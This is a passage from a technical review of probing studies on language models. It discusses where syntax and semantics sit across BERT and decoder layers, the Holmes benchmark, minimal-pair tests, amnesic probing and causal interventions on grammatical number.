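| 1 | 6.8% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 77.9% |
| 3 | 42.7% | 85.8% | 81.8% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 85.1% | 91.7% |
| 12 | 90.2% | 92.9% | 69.6% | 90.4% |

Early magnets matter far more for tagging and late ones more for sentiment, which fits the order from syntax to meaning in BERT. The early effect is large, but random tokens are the wrong comparison for it, because strong repelling tokens are mostly function words, which are good clues to the tags of their neighbours. To show that being a magnet matters, the researchers would have to remove the same number of function words that are weak magnets.

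The tagging result for the late layers has a different problem. At both layer 10 and layer 11, removing magnets (strongly attracting tokens) gives the same accuracy as removing random tokens, to four decimal places. Zeroing a word's vector so near the output should at least risk changing that word's tag, so the identical scores suggest that the tagging model had few magnets there to remove. If so, the experiment doesn't show that magnets are unimportant for syntax.

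The reported starting accuracies may also be swapped. The paper gives 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment, yet the damaged tagger scores 94.9%. A swap would not change the main pattern, but anyone reproducing the numbers should settle this first.

There is no comparable experiment for the decoders. Liu and colleagues say that repeating the input makes the removal test difficult to adapt, and they claim no causal link for models other than BERT.

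### Carrying a probe to another model

All these comparisons measure each model separately. A more direct test of whether two models hold information in the same form is to build a probe on one and use it on the other. Armstrong and colleagues did this in 11 decoders of 1 to 72 billion parameters, using sentiment probes and a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. They fitted the linear maps between models on unlabeled texts.

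The sentiment probes scored 81.7% on their new models with a map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions, compared with 89.5% for probes built there from labelled examples. Adding 256 unlabelled reviews raised the score from 81.7% to 89.6%. The probes scored 57.5% with a map fitted only on school mathematics problems, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The results for correct answers show how specific the map's texts have to be. On ARC, a set of science questions, the carried direction achieved only 16% of the improvement that the model's own direction gave, although the map's texts included 600 ARC questions. Those texts contained no candidate answers, whereas the direction is applied to a question followed by an answer. Adding suitable question-and-answer texts raised the figure to 88%.

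A failed transfer of a BERT probe would therefore be hard to interpret unless the map had been fitted on the right kind of text. A successful transfer would support the claim that the two models encode a property in linearly related ways, which similar layer curves cannot show. But sentiment and answer correctness are not linguistic tasks of the kind the BERT studies tested, so their transfer is not evidence for a shared order of syntax and semantics.

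Three features of the set-up also made the problem easier than it would be for grammar. All 11 models were decoders. The probes read the last token of a prompt, which can reflect everything before it, so it didn't matter that decoders don't use later words when they process a token. The researchers took the vectors for these two tasks at three-quarters of each model's depth, without looking for the best layer. Transferring a part-of-speech probe from BERT to Llama would require matching individual words across two tokenisers and fitting maps between many pairs of layers. The pairs that worked best would show whether the same relative depth is the right place to compare models.

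## Literature reviews and shared benchmarks

Researchers have gone beyond individual studies by tallying results across the literature and by running the same probes on many models. However, the literature they tallied is mostly about BERT, and the largest shared benchmark does not record how probe performance changes across layers.

### A systematic review of 337 articles

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) is a systematic review of experiments on syntactic knowledge in Transformers. Systematic reviews follow written rules for finding, selecting and coding articles, so that readers can trace the conclusions back to the evidence. The researchers found 636 candidates by searching Google Scholar by keyword and following citations to and from six earlier reviews. They excluded studies of other architectures and of translation models, papers without experiments,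 theses and blog posts, which left 337 articles, none later than July 2025.

The review records 26 properties of each article, such as its models, languages and methods, and collects more than 3,000 individual results. AI tools helped extract some of the properties. In a check of 50 articles, the extracted descriptions were 97% accurate for test materials and 93% for methods.

Two counts by Graichen and colleagues bear on the claims about BERT's layers. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Among the 56 probing studies that reported where in the model their probes worked best, the middle layers were the most common location. Graichen and colleagues add that these studies typically describe syntax as stronger in the middle layers, without claiming that it is found only there.

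### Why the counts are weaker than they look

The 85% figure depends on what each study counted as success. Probes recover some syntax even from untrained networks, so success means little unless a study also requires the trained model to do better than an untrained one. In the review's own data, probing success hardly varied between syntactic phenomena, although the models' behaviour on grammar tests varied a good deal. Graichen and colleagues conclude that successful probing alone does not reliably measure how good a model's syntactic representations are.

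Publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more often than negative ones, probably raises the figure further. Suppose 60% of all probing experiments succeed, and researchers publish every success but only a quarter of the rest. Out of 100 experiments, they would publish 60 successes and 10 other results, a success rate of 86%. Graichen and colleagues did not estimate the bias, but they argue that models encode a non-trivial amount of syntax even allowing for it. That conclusion is safe for BERT because of the controls with untrained networks, and the 85% figure adds little to that evidence.

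The count of best layers has a different problem, which the review mentions in a footnote. Studies disagree about where "middle" ends and "upper" begins. In BERT-base, the middle third of the network is layers 5 to 8, and the middle half is layers 4 to 9. Jawahar and colleagues' probe for swapped words did best at layer 9, which is a middle layer only under the wider definition. That definition would also include half of all peaks if they were scattered at random. The count also leaves out most of the probing studies, because they named no best location. Some of them may have looked at only one layer, but others may have found a curve too flat to have a clear peak.

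Nor are the 56 studies 56 independent tests, because so much of the literature examines the same few models in the same language.

| What the review counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Results that concern BERT itself | 30% |
| Results that concern BERT or one of its variants | 58% |
| Articles that test English only | 69% |
| Articles that cover a single category of syntax | 62% |
| Articles that study both encoders and decoders | 13% |

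The 337 articles include the 2019 studies by Tenney and colleagues, Jawahar and colleagues, and Hewitt and Manning, so the review's support for the reference findings comes partly from those findings themselves. Graichen and colleagues report that an earlier systematic review, *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), also placed much of the syntactic information in the middle layers. But they used that review's list of syntax studies to find articles, so the two reviews share some evidence and their agreement is not fully independent.

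The review also provides little evidence about current models, because studies of decoders almost never used probing as their main method. Graichen and colleagues suspect this is a historical accident, since most work on decoders dates from 2024 and 2025, when probing had already become less popular. They count 24 probing studies of encoders in 2022 and only 9 in 2023, after Belinkov's critique of the method appeared in a journal. The claim that syntax is in the middle layers is therefore well attested for encoders like BERT, but the number of articles supporting it should not make anyone more confident that it holds for a decoder like Llama.

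### A mostly empty grid

An earlier survey shows that researchers have probed models and tasks unevenly. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Holmes: A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, started from about 28,000 papers published between 2015 and August 2023. They filtered these by how often "probe" and "probing" occurred, read the remaining 493, and added some well-known studies that used other terms. They ended up with 274 relevant studies, which together covered 289 tasks and 161 models.

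A table with a row for every task and a column for every model would have 46,529 cells. Researchers had tested BERT on 72% of the tasks and RoBERTa on 42%, but only three models had been tested on more than 20%. Part of speech, the most popular task, had been tried on 23% of the models, and no other task on more than 20%. At most about a fifth of the cells can therefore be filled, and probably far fewer are.

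With so many gaps, averages of published scores mean very little. If one model's scores are mostly for part of speech and another's are mostly for coreference, the difference between their averages reflects the tasks as much as the models. Comparing only the tasks two models share doesn't help much either. If two models had each been tested on a fifth of the 289 tasks, chosen independently, they would share about 12. The real overlap depends on which tasks are popular, and the shared scores may still come from probes of different sizes on different layers.

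Layer orders are even harder to compare than scores. Establishing an order requires testing several tasks on the same model with the same kind of probe, so a study of one task can't contribute to it.

The grid also helps explain how BERT became the usual reference point. For most tasks, it is the model most likely to have a published result, which makes it convenient to compare with but doesn't show whether it is typical.

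The controls were developed on an even smaller share of the possible combinations of models and tasks. Waldis and colleagues classify about one in eight studies as mainly about method, including the work on control tasks and description length. Together, these studies used only 24 models and 36 tasks.

### How Holmes works

Waldis and colleagues built the Holmes benchmark to fill gaps in earlier probing research. It applies the same procedure to 208 English datasets covering 66 linguistic phenomena in five groups.

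| Group | Datasets | Examples of what the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 19 | Whether subject and verb agree; whether an irregular form is right |
| Syntax | 75 | Part of speech; dependencies; depth of the syntax tree |
| Semantics | 67 | Semantic roles; named entities; tense |
| Reasoning | 19 | Whether a sentence is negated; which words the negation affects |
| Discourse | 28 | Coreference; sentence order; rhetorical structure |

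For each dataset, the researchers ran the text through a frozen model and took the vectors from its last layer. They used the vector of a single word or the average over a phrase or sentence, depending on the task. They then trained a linear probe with five random seeds and scored it on held-out examples. They did this for 59 models, from static word vectors to decoders with 70 billion parameters.

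They also checked the probes in three ways. The standard deviation across seeds averaged 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Compression averaged 1.9, so the representations roughly halved the number of bits needed to send the labels. Selectivity averaged 0.31.

These checks are more thorough than in most probing studies, but to save computation, Waldis and colleagues measured selectivity only for models with 10 to 200 million parameters. Larger models need this check most, since wider vectors seem to make memorising easier. Waldis and colleagues also report that datasets with higher scores tend to have higher selectivity (a rank correlation of 0.65), which they take as strong evidence that the scores are reliable. Some of that correlation is automatic, because selectivity is the score minus the score on random labels.

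Holmes and the BERT studies are best compared by individual dataset, because their task groups don't match. Holmes has no surface group, so it counts Jawahar and colleagues' sentence length task as syntax and their word content task as semantics. It also counts subject number (singular or plural) as syntax, whereas Jawahar and colleagues counted it as semantics.

The label "Morphology" is misleading in another way. All 19 datasets in that group come from BLiMP and Zorro, two collections of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. The probe classifies each sentence separately as acceptable or unacceptable. In all, 88 of the 208 datasets have this format. Li and Subramani instead predicted a word's inflection from its vector, which is a different and probably easier task.

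### Size, architecture and instruction tuning

Holmes ranks models by their mean winning rate, which is the percentage of comparisons with other models that a model wins:

$$\mathrm{mwr}(m) = \frac{100}{|D|\,(|M|-1)} \sum_{d \in D}\; \sum_{m' \neq m} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{score}_d(m) > \mathrm{score}_d(m')\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of datasets, $M$ is the set of models, and the bracket equals 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The measure can combine datasets with very different scores, but it ignores the size of each win. Suppose model A scores 90.1, 90.1 and 60 on three datasets, and model B scores 90, 90 and 85. A wins two of the three comparisons, although B is nearly as good on two datasets and far better on the third.

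A model's winning rate also changes when someone adds models to the comparison, even if the model's own scores stay the same. New code therefore can't be expected to reproduce a published winning rate unless it uses the same set of models. Scores on individual datasets are better targets for replication.

No model was best at everything, though FLAN-UL2, an instruction-tuned encoder-decoder model, came first overall. Larger models generally did better. In the Pythia and T5 families, the winning rates for morphology and syntax jumped at around half a billion and one billion parameters, respectively, and then grew slowly. The rates for the other three groups rose more steadily.

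Scores were also higher for morphology and syntax than for semantics, reasoning and discourse. Waldis and colleagues infer that models learn patterns among nearby words well but handle wider context poorly. That may be true, but raw scores are not comparable across tasks, so a lower score for discourse doesn't by itself show that the models learned less about it.

Among models with up to 220 million parameters, five encoders had a winning rate of 52%, compared with 21% for six decoders. The gap was widest for morphology and syntax. The models also differ in training text, so the gap may not be due to architecture alone.

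The effect of instruction tuning, which trains a finished model further to follow written instructions, was less consistent. Waldis and colleagues compared 11 tuned models with the models they started from. The winning rate for morphology rose in nine of the pairs, but the overall rate rose in six and fell in five. Results differed even among four tuned versions of the same model, Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters:

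| Change in winning rate | Tülu-2 | Orca-2 | Llama-2-Chat | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | +6% | 0% | +9% | +26% |
| Syntax | +3% | −4% | +6% | +9% |
| Semantics | −13% | −6% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning | +1% | +3% | +7% | +8% |
| Discourse | −13% | −2% | +1% | +2% |
| Overall | −4% | −3% | +4% | +7% |

Waldis and colleagues suggest that the quality of the instructions matters more than their number, since Vicuna's tuning used 125,000 examples and Tülu's about 330,000. They also conclude that tuning makes models better at mimicking language than at understanding it. Four versions of one model that differ this much are weak evidence for any general claim about tuning, but their differences do show that a probing result for a base model shouldn't be assumed to hold for its chat version without a new test.

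### Does the last layer put decoders at a disadvantage?

Holmes probes only the last layer, so it can rank models but cannot show where in a model the information sits, which Waldis and colleagues list as a limitation. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) calls the last layer the most prevalent choice for probing large language models, and defends it by arguing that this layer builds on all the others and should in theory contain the richest context. Most of the layer studies contradict that expectation, finding the best results in lower layers.

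A benchmark that probes only the last layer can distort a ranking, because some models lose more than others between their best layer and their last. In Fayyaz and colleagues' compression figures for dependencies, BERT's lead over XLNet was only 8% when each model was probed at its best layer, but 52% at the last layer.

XLNet is not an ordinary decoder, so this shows only that such a distortion can happen. Holmes contains a hint that it does happen in decoders. Waldis and colleagues measured part-of-speech accuracy for the 20 most common tokens, such as "the". Probes on BERT and RoBERTa were more accurate and more consistent than probes on GPT-2, and even probes on Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters did not match them. The researchers attribute this to the decoder's lack of right-hand context, which makes a token's vector depend heavily on its position. But a probe only has to recognise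 the word "the" to label it as a determiner, whatever follows it. If that is difficult, the last layer may have replaced information about the current word with information about the next one, and a lower layer might do much better.

Other evidence suggests the effect is limited. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models for 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. Intermediate layers beat the last layer in every model, with the best results at about 60% of the depth on average. However, choosing the best layer and the best point within it to read the vectors raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. These tasks classify whole texts, so the gain could be larger for tasks that classify single words.

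In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, probe accuracy on a grammatical task stayed high through the final layers of Qwen3 models, with no late loss. The task was to identify who is leaving in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". With only 48 sentences, the test would have missed a small decline.

Encoders also lose information in their top layers. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a 2020 set of probes for BERT in which most features were easiest to read from a middle layer and performance dropped drastically in the last one. Holmes therefore puts both kinds of model at a disadvantage. The comparison depends on how much that disadvantage differs between them, which none of these studies measured on the models being compared.

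Encoders also score higher on the original form of BLiMP, which involves no choice of layer. Researchers check whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Graichen and colleagues analysed 134 published BLiMP averages and found that decoders scored about nine points lower than encoders, after allowing for the amount of training text. The encoders in that analysis were all small, so it can't show whether the gap persists in large models.

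Using the last layer probably explains some, but not all, of the decoders' deficit in Holmes. Decoders' lack of right-hand context must also contribute, since it affects every layer. It is hard to guess how much each contributes from the winning rates, because a gain of two or three points could turn many narrow losses into wins. Running Holmes on every layer of the same 11 small models would answer the question, and Waldis and colleagues say their code is easy to adapt for this. The best layer would have to be chosen on separate data because, as *Encoded but Not Decoded* acknowledges about its own scores, taking the maximum over many layers makes a model look better than it is, and deeper models have more layers to choose from.

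### FlashHolmes and its uses

Holmes requires a lot of computation for large models. For one with 70 billion parameters, it takes about six GPU days to compute the vectors and two more days to run the probes. FlashHolmes, a lighter version that Waldis and colleagues released with it, leaves out 18 datasets that require a licence and trains on 1/32 of the examples. This cuts the computation to about 3% of the original. In 95% of cases, a model's rank should differ by no more than about 1.5 places from its rank on the full benchmark.

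That guarantee applies only to ranks. Probes trained on less data usually score lower, so FlashHolmes scores should not be compared with scores from the full version. Neighbouring ranks should be treated as tied.

Later studies have mostly used FlashHolmes to compare versions of a model. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compared an encoder that stores word position separately from meaning with similar encoders, including one with the same number of parameters, over five seeds. The last-layer problem is probably smaller here because the models are alike. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) used FlashHolmes to test the linguistic competence of models whose representations had been made less similar to human brain activity.

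The choice of layer matters more in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026). Oota and colleagues compressed decoders of 1 to 14 billion parameters by storing the weights less precisely or removing some of them. FlashHolmes scores for discourse, syntax and morphology fell, but with most compression methods the models' vectors predicted brain activity about as well as before. They conclude that linguistic competence and similarity to the brain can change independently. However, they used each model's best layer for the brain predictions, while the linguistic scores came from the last layer if they kept FlashHolmes's standard setting. In that case, compression might have damaged the last layer and spared the middle ones, which would produce the same pattern even if the two do not change independently.

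Literature reviews also draw on Holmes. In a 2025 conference paper, *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, Rocchetti and Ferrara report that models encode syntax and morphology better than semantics. Their evidence comes largely from Holmes, so citing both as separate evidence would count the same last-layer scores twice.

### Shared tests that record layers

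The Holmes benchmark website offers the evaluation code, a leaderboard of more than 50 models and a tool for comparing individual datasets. A study of model layers could reuse the datasets, but the rankings don't include layer-by-layer results to compare a new model against.

Older shared material is the most useful for that purpose. SentEval, the collection that Jawahar and colleagues used for BERT, is still in use. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), a study of decoders such as Pythia-6.9B, ran SentEval tasks on every layer, with 100,000 training and 10,000 test examples per task. Tests of that size can detect much smaller differences between layers than a 48-sentence benchmark can.

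The results are not directly comparable with BERT's, even on the same sentences, because the decoder probes use the last token's vector, while Jawahar and colleagues used the vector of the marker at the start. In a decoder, that marker's vector would contain no information about the sentence. A fair comparison would summarize sentences the same way for both models, such as by averaging all the word vectors. This would require measuring BERT again instead of copying the 2019 scores.

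*Decoding Probing* (2024) produces layer profiles differently, by training classifiers on a model's intermediate layers to distinguish the grammatical sentence in a pair from the ungrammatical one. Earlier work with such pairs compared only the whole model's probabilities. Holmes has already turned BLiMP into this kind of classification task, so 67 of Holmes's datasets could produce layer curves with few changes. These curves would show where a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but testing the order from parts of speech to coreference would require the word and span labels in the rest of Holmes.

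## Behavioural and causal tests of what probes find

A probing result can replicate with new seeds, languages and models even if none of the models uses the information. Unused information should be expected because each layer of a Transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so much of the information from the input words remains in the vector. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers either compare probe scores with the model's behaviour or change its vectors and observe its output.

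A gap between probing and behaviour can also come from the tests themselves. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, had Llama 3 models rank phrases from Latin sermons by how closely they parallel a given phrase. Probes scored 0.93 out of 1, but the models scored only 0.17 to 0.18 when prompted for an answer. Ranking the phrases purely by their distance in the text scored 0.98, because parallel phrases are usually close together. The prompts listed the phrases in random order to hide that clue, so the probe may have relied on information that the prompted model never received, rather than on knowledge that the model couldn't express.

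### Probe scores and minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, so that only one of them is correct:

- The guests who conceal every waiter donate.
- The guests who conceal every waiter donates.

The subject "guests" is plural and requires "donate", although the nearer noun, "waiter", is singular. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For a decoder, the score is the sum of each word's log-probability given the words before it. For an encoder, researchers mask one word at a time and add up the log-probabilities of the masked words. BLiMP has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 patterns, which fall into 13 grammatical phenomena.

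*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* compared BLiMP accuracy with probe scores in 32 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters (21 decoders, 7 encoders and 4 encoder-decoders). The models included BERT's relatives RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, but not BERT itself. The researchers trained three linear probes for dependency trees. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, and the second was a variant that rotates the vectors and rescales each dimension, which makes it less prone to memorising. The third predicts which word each word attaches to, so it also has to get the direction of the link right.

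They subtracted each word's starting vector from its hidden states to reduce the influence of word meaning, and used the layer where the structural or head-word probe did best on ordinary news text. For GPT-2, the best layers matched earlier results, which is a check on the code. For most models, the best layer was in the first half of the network, below the relative depth of about 0.6 that Hewitt and Manning found in BERT.

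The researchers then fitted a linear regression with one data point per model:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the model's accuracy on minimal pairs, $x_1$ is the syntax probe's score on the grammatical sentences of those pairs, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The term $x_2$ is the score of a control probe that predicts how far apart two words of the same class are in GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. It allows for the possibility that some models simply have better vectors in general. These are the results for all of BLiMP without the control:

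| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotated variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

Adjusted R² is the share of the variation that the probe explains, with a correction that can make it slightly negative. A slope of 0.133 means that if a probe recovers ten percentage points more links in one model than in another, the first model should score only 1.3 points higher on minimal pairs.

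Repeating this for each phenomenon gave 39 regressions, two of which were significant. Both concerned anaphor agreement (whether a word like "herself" matches the noun it refers to). The control probe, which has nothing to do with syntax, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so an isolated significant result may mean little. For subject-verb agreement, all three slopes were negative, but none was significant.

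### How far the negative result reaches

The overall result is weaker evidence against a relationship than it first appears. The structural probe's R² corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one. For the individual phenomena, after correction for 13 tests, the strongest correlation must be about 0.5 or more to be significant. The models are also not independent, since they include five Llamas, four versions of GPT-2 and four of Pythia.

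The range of scores is also narrow. Across BLiMP as a whole, the structural probe recovers roughly 65 to 80% of links, and the models judge roughly 78 to 86% of pairs correctly. A narrow range lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship stays the same:

$$r' = \frac{r u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 u^2}}$$

In this formula, $r$ is the correlation in a wider population of models, and $u$ is the spread of probe scores in the sample divided by their spread in that population. If $r$ is 0.6 and the sample has a third of the population's spread, the expected correlation in the sample is 0.24. Using each model's best layer probably reduces the spread further. For example, most layers of the three-billion-parameter T5 score poorly, but the best one recovers over 70% of links. The layer where a probe scores best also may not be the layer that most affects the model's choice of verb.

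Probe scores and minimal pairs also measure different things. The example sentence has six links, but only the one between "guests" and "donate" determines the verb's form. A probe that misses this link and finds the other five still scores 83%. The researchers therefore checked only the decisive link in four difficult patterns. In three of them, for most models, the probe's success on that link matched the model's success on the pair in only 40 to 60% of cases.

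The probe's results and the model's judgements agreed about as often as two unrelated results would. For example, if a probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model judges 70% of pairs correctly, they agree by chance in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of cases. A comparison within each model was similarly negative. Only 8 of the 67 patterns had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they judged correctly. These finer tests support the paper's conclusion better than the regressions do, because they don't depend on differences between models.

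The negative finding in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* rules out using a tree-probe score as a substitute for a grammar test. The paper also argues that this finding "preempts" the question of whether models use what probes find, but that goes too far. All 32 models could use the subject-verb link to choose the verb and still fail on particular pairs for other reasons, such as a strong preference for a common word.

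### Probe scores and language-modelling quality

In an earlier study, *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) found that probe scores do track model quality, but mainly when some of the models are bad. They asked whether a model must rediscover the regularities that linguists describe to predict words well. They trained a model, deleted its smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained it again. If linguistic structure were a by-product of having too many weights, deleting weights should remove it without harming word prediction.

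Researchers deleted weights from a small, six-layer RoBERTa and from CoVe, an older LSTM encoder trained for translation. Deleting up to 60% of the weights did little harm to either. When deletion raised the models' error, probe scores generally fell too, more steeply for constituents than for parts of speech.

Among the better versions of CoVe, however, the link between error and probe score was not statistically significant for any of the four probes (p = 0.16 to 0.73). Nikoulina and colleagues also measured description length, which was flat over an even wider range of good models. The 32 models in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* are all undamaged, so their range may be too narrow to show a similar relationship. The parallel is only suggestive, because one study measured prediction error and the other grammatical judgments.

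In another experiment, the researchers trained CoVe with an extra objective that pushed the similarities between nearby words' vectors towards random values. Some versions had nearly the lowest translation error but only mediocre tree scores. Good performance apparently doesn't require trees that a linear probe can read, although CoVe's decoder may have compensated for some of the damage to its encoder.

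### BERT's layers without a probe

Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, looked for the layer pattern in BERT's own predictions. They masked each of 55,590 tokens in a collection of web reviews, one at a time. They passed each layer's vector from BERT-base to the output layer, which normally receives only the last layer's, and recorded the top prediction.

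In "they fixed my ___ doors", where the missing word is "garage", the model's top prediction at layer 3 is "own". By layer 12 it is "car", with "garage" second. For each layer, the researchers counted how often the top prediction was the original word and how often it had the right part of speech. The expected layer was 3.68 for part of speech and 5.22 for the exact word. They conclude that the pattern from probing studies replicates, with syntax in the lower to middle layers and meaning spread across the network.

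Word identity inflates ordinary probe scores but can't explain the part-of-speech result, which makes that result valuable. The word is hidden, so BERT has to infer its part of speech from context, and it still does so early.

The comparison with meaning is less convincing. A guess that matches the exact word almost always has the right part of speech too, so exact-word matches, being harder, would come later regardless of the order of processing. If gains were spread evenly over the 12 layers, the expected layer would be 6.5, so even the exact-word gains come slightly early.

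The expected layer also varies more between word classes than between the two measures. For part of speech, it ranges from 1.80 for particles, such as the "to" in "to go", to 6.68 for proper nouns. Aoyama and Schneider also caution that BERT's intermediate layers were never trained to feed directly into the output layer. A poor prediction at layer 3 may mean that the information is there in a form the output layer can't use.

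### Changing a word's grammatical number

Interventions test use more directly, because the researcher changes the information and lets the model finish its computation. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, describe a case with these two beginnings:

- The author near the senators (continues with "is")
- The authors near the senators (continues with "are")

The researcher runs both through a decoder and saves the vectors of "author" and "authors" after some layer. A linear probe that separates singular from plural does so along one direction, $\mathbf{a}$, here scaled to length 1. The product $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{a}$ says how far a vector $\mathbf{h}$ extends in that direction. The researcher can then remove this part of the singular vector $\mathbf{h}_s$ or replace it with the corresponding part of the plural vector $\mathbf{h}_p$:

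$$\text{remove: } \mathbf{h}_s - (\mathbf{h}_s\cdot\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{a} \qquad\qquad \text{replace: } \mathbf{h}_s + (\mathbf{h}_p\cdot\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{h}_s\cdot\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{a}$$

Suppose that the vectors have only two numbers, with $\mathbf{h}_s = (2, -1)$, $\mathbf{h}_p = (1, 3)$ and $\mathbf{a} = (0, 1)$. Removal gives $(2, 0)$, and replacement gives $(2, 3)$, which keeps the rest of "author" but has the number of "authors". If the model uses this direction to choose the verb, replacement should make "are" more likely. The size of the effect is

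$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})}\cdot\frac{p^*(\text{are})}{p^*(\text{is})}\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability before the change and $p^*$ the probability after it. If "is" falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and "are" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the effect is log 12, or about 2.5. No effect gives 0.

Replacement is a more specific test than removal because it should produce a particular new verb, whereas removal should only make the model do worse, which any damage could do. Replacement also goes further than Li and Subramani's steering of inflection, which checked only a classifier's output. But a replacement can fail even if the model uses number, because the model may already have copied that information to a later word.

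### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar and colleagues removed properties from BERT-base's representations to test which ones it needs for predicting words. Their method, amnesic probing, trains a linear probe, removes the directions that the probe uses, and trains a new probe on what is left. It repeats this until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

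They applied the method just before BERT's output layer, once with the word to be predicted visible in the input and once with it masked. BERT normally gets 94% of visible words and 57 to 58% of masked words right. The table gives its accuracy after each removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy, visible | Visible: property removed | Visible: random removed | Masked: property removed | Masked: random removed |
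|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

Probes can find phrase boundaries with about 84% accuracy, but removing the boundary information does not harm predictions for visible words. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags does far more damage than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses parts of speech, dependencies and named entities to predict words but does not use phrase boundaries at this point in the network, though they suggest it may use them earlier. They also report almost no correlation (0.085) between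 a property's probe accuracy and its importance. With only six properties, however, a rank correlation would have needed to be about 0.9 to be significant.

The evidence is good for parts of speech and poor for dependencies. The method took out 820 directions to remove dependency relations from masked words, which is more than the 768 dimensions of the vectors, so nothing was left. Removing random directions did exactly the same damage. Phrase boundaries seem to matter slightly when the word is masked, since removing their ends lowers the score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions.

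### Corrections to the removal method

Much of this damage may come from the size of the intervention. Each round removes as many directions as there are labels, so erasing a property with many labels removes more of the vector. The 45-tag version removed 585 directions for visible words. The average vectors of 45 classes differ along at most 44 directions, so a much smaller change should be enough to make those averages identical. Arora and colleagues note that later work has been surprisingly successful at erasing linear information using such class averages.

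Nikoulina and colleagues used a different correction, retraining BERT's output layer after the same kind of removal so that it could adapt to the altered vectors. The error on masked words then rose by only 0.70 for a set of 50 detailed part-of-speech tags. Elazar and colleagues, who did not retrain, measured a change of 7.26 in BERT's predictions after removing their 45 tags. The two measures should be roughly equal if BERT's probabilities are accurate. Differences in data may explain some of the gap, but most of the damage measured without retraining probably occurred because the output layer had not been trained on the altered vectors. However, retraining changes the model whose behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

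Nikoulina and colleagues also tried to predict the damage from the text and its labels alone. They divided the uncertainty of the labels by the uncertainty of the text:

$$\rho = \frac{H[T]}{H[W]}$$

The higher this ratio, the more the labels reveal about the words. Across four sets of labels, the damage rose with it:

| Labels removed | ρ | Rise in BERT's error |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.18 | 0.13 |
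| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Part of speech, 50 tags | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Part of speech, 48 tags from OntoNotes | 0.42 | 0.87 |

They present a proof that error must rise with ρ, but it requires ρ to be greater than 1 − σ, which is hard to meet. Here σ is the share of the whole sentence's information that a vector holds about its word. If a 20-word sentence contains 120 bits and at most 10 come from one word, σ is at most about 0.08, so ρ would have to exceed about 0.92. The measured values are far below that, so the support for the trend comes from the experiments.

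The proof also holds for any labels computable from the text, including non-linguistic ones such as the first letter of each word. Removing such labels would raise the error because it would take away information about which word to predict. A rise in error after removing parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that BERT reasons with grammatical categories. A specific change in behaviour, such as from "is" to "are", is much harder to explain as a loss of information.

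### A shared test for interventions

Arora and colleagues turned the replacement test into a benchmark of 29 English tasks, including agreement and the licensing of words such as "any". They compared seven ways of finding the direction $\mathbf{a}$ in Pythia decoders of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 400 training and 100 test examples per task. In each layer, they took the word position where replacement had the largest effect, then averaged over layers and tasks. These are the results for the largest model:

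| How the method chooses the direction | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search: trains it to produce the other word | 9.95 | 2.48 |
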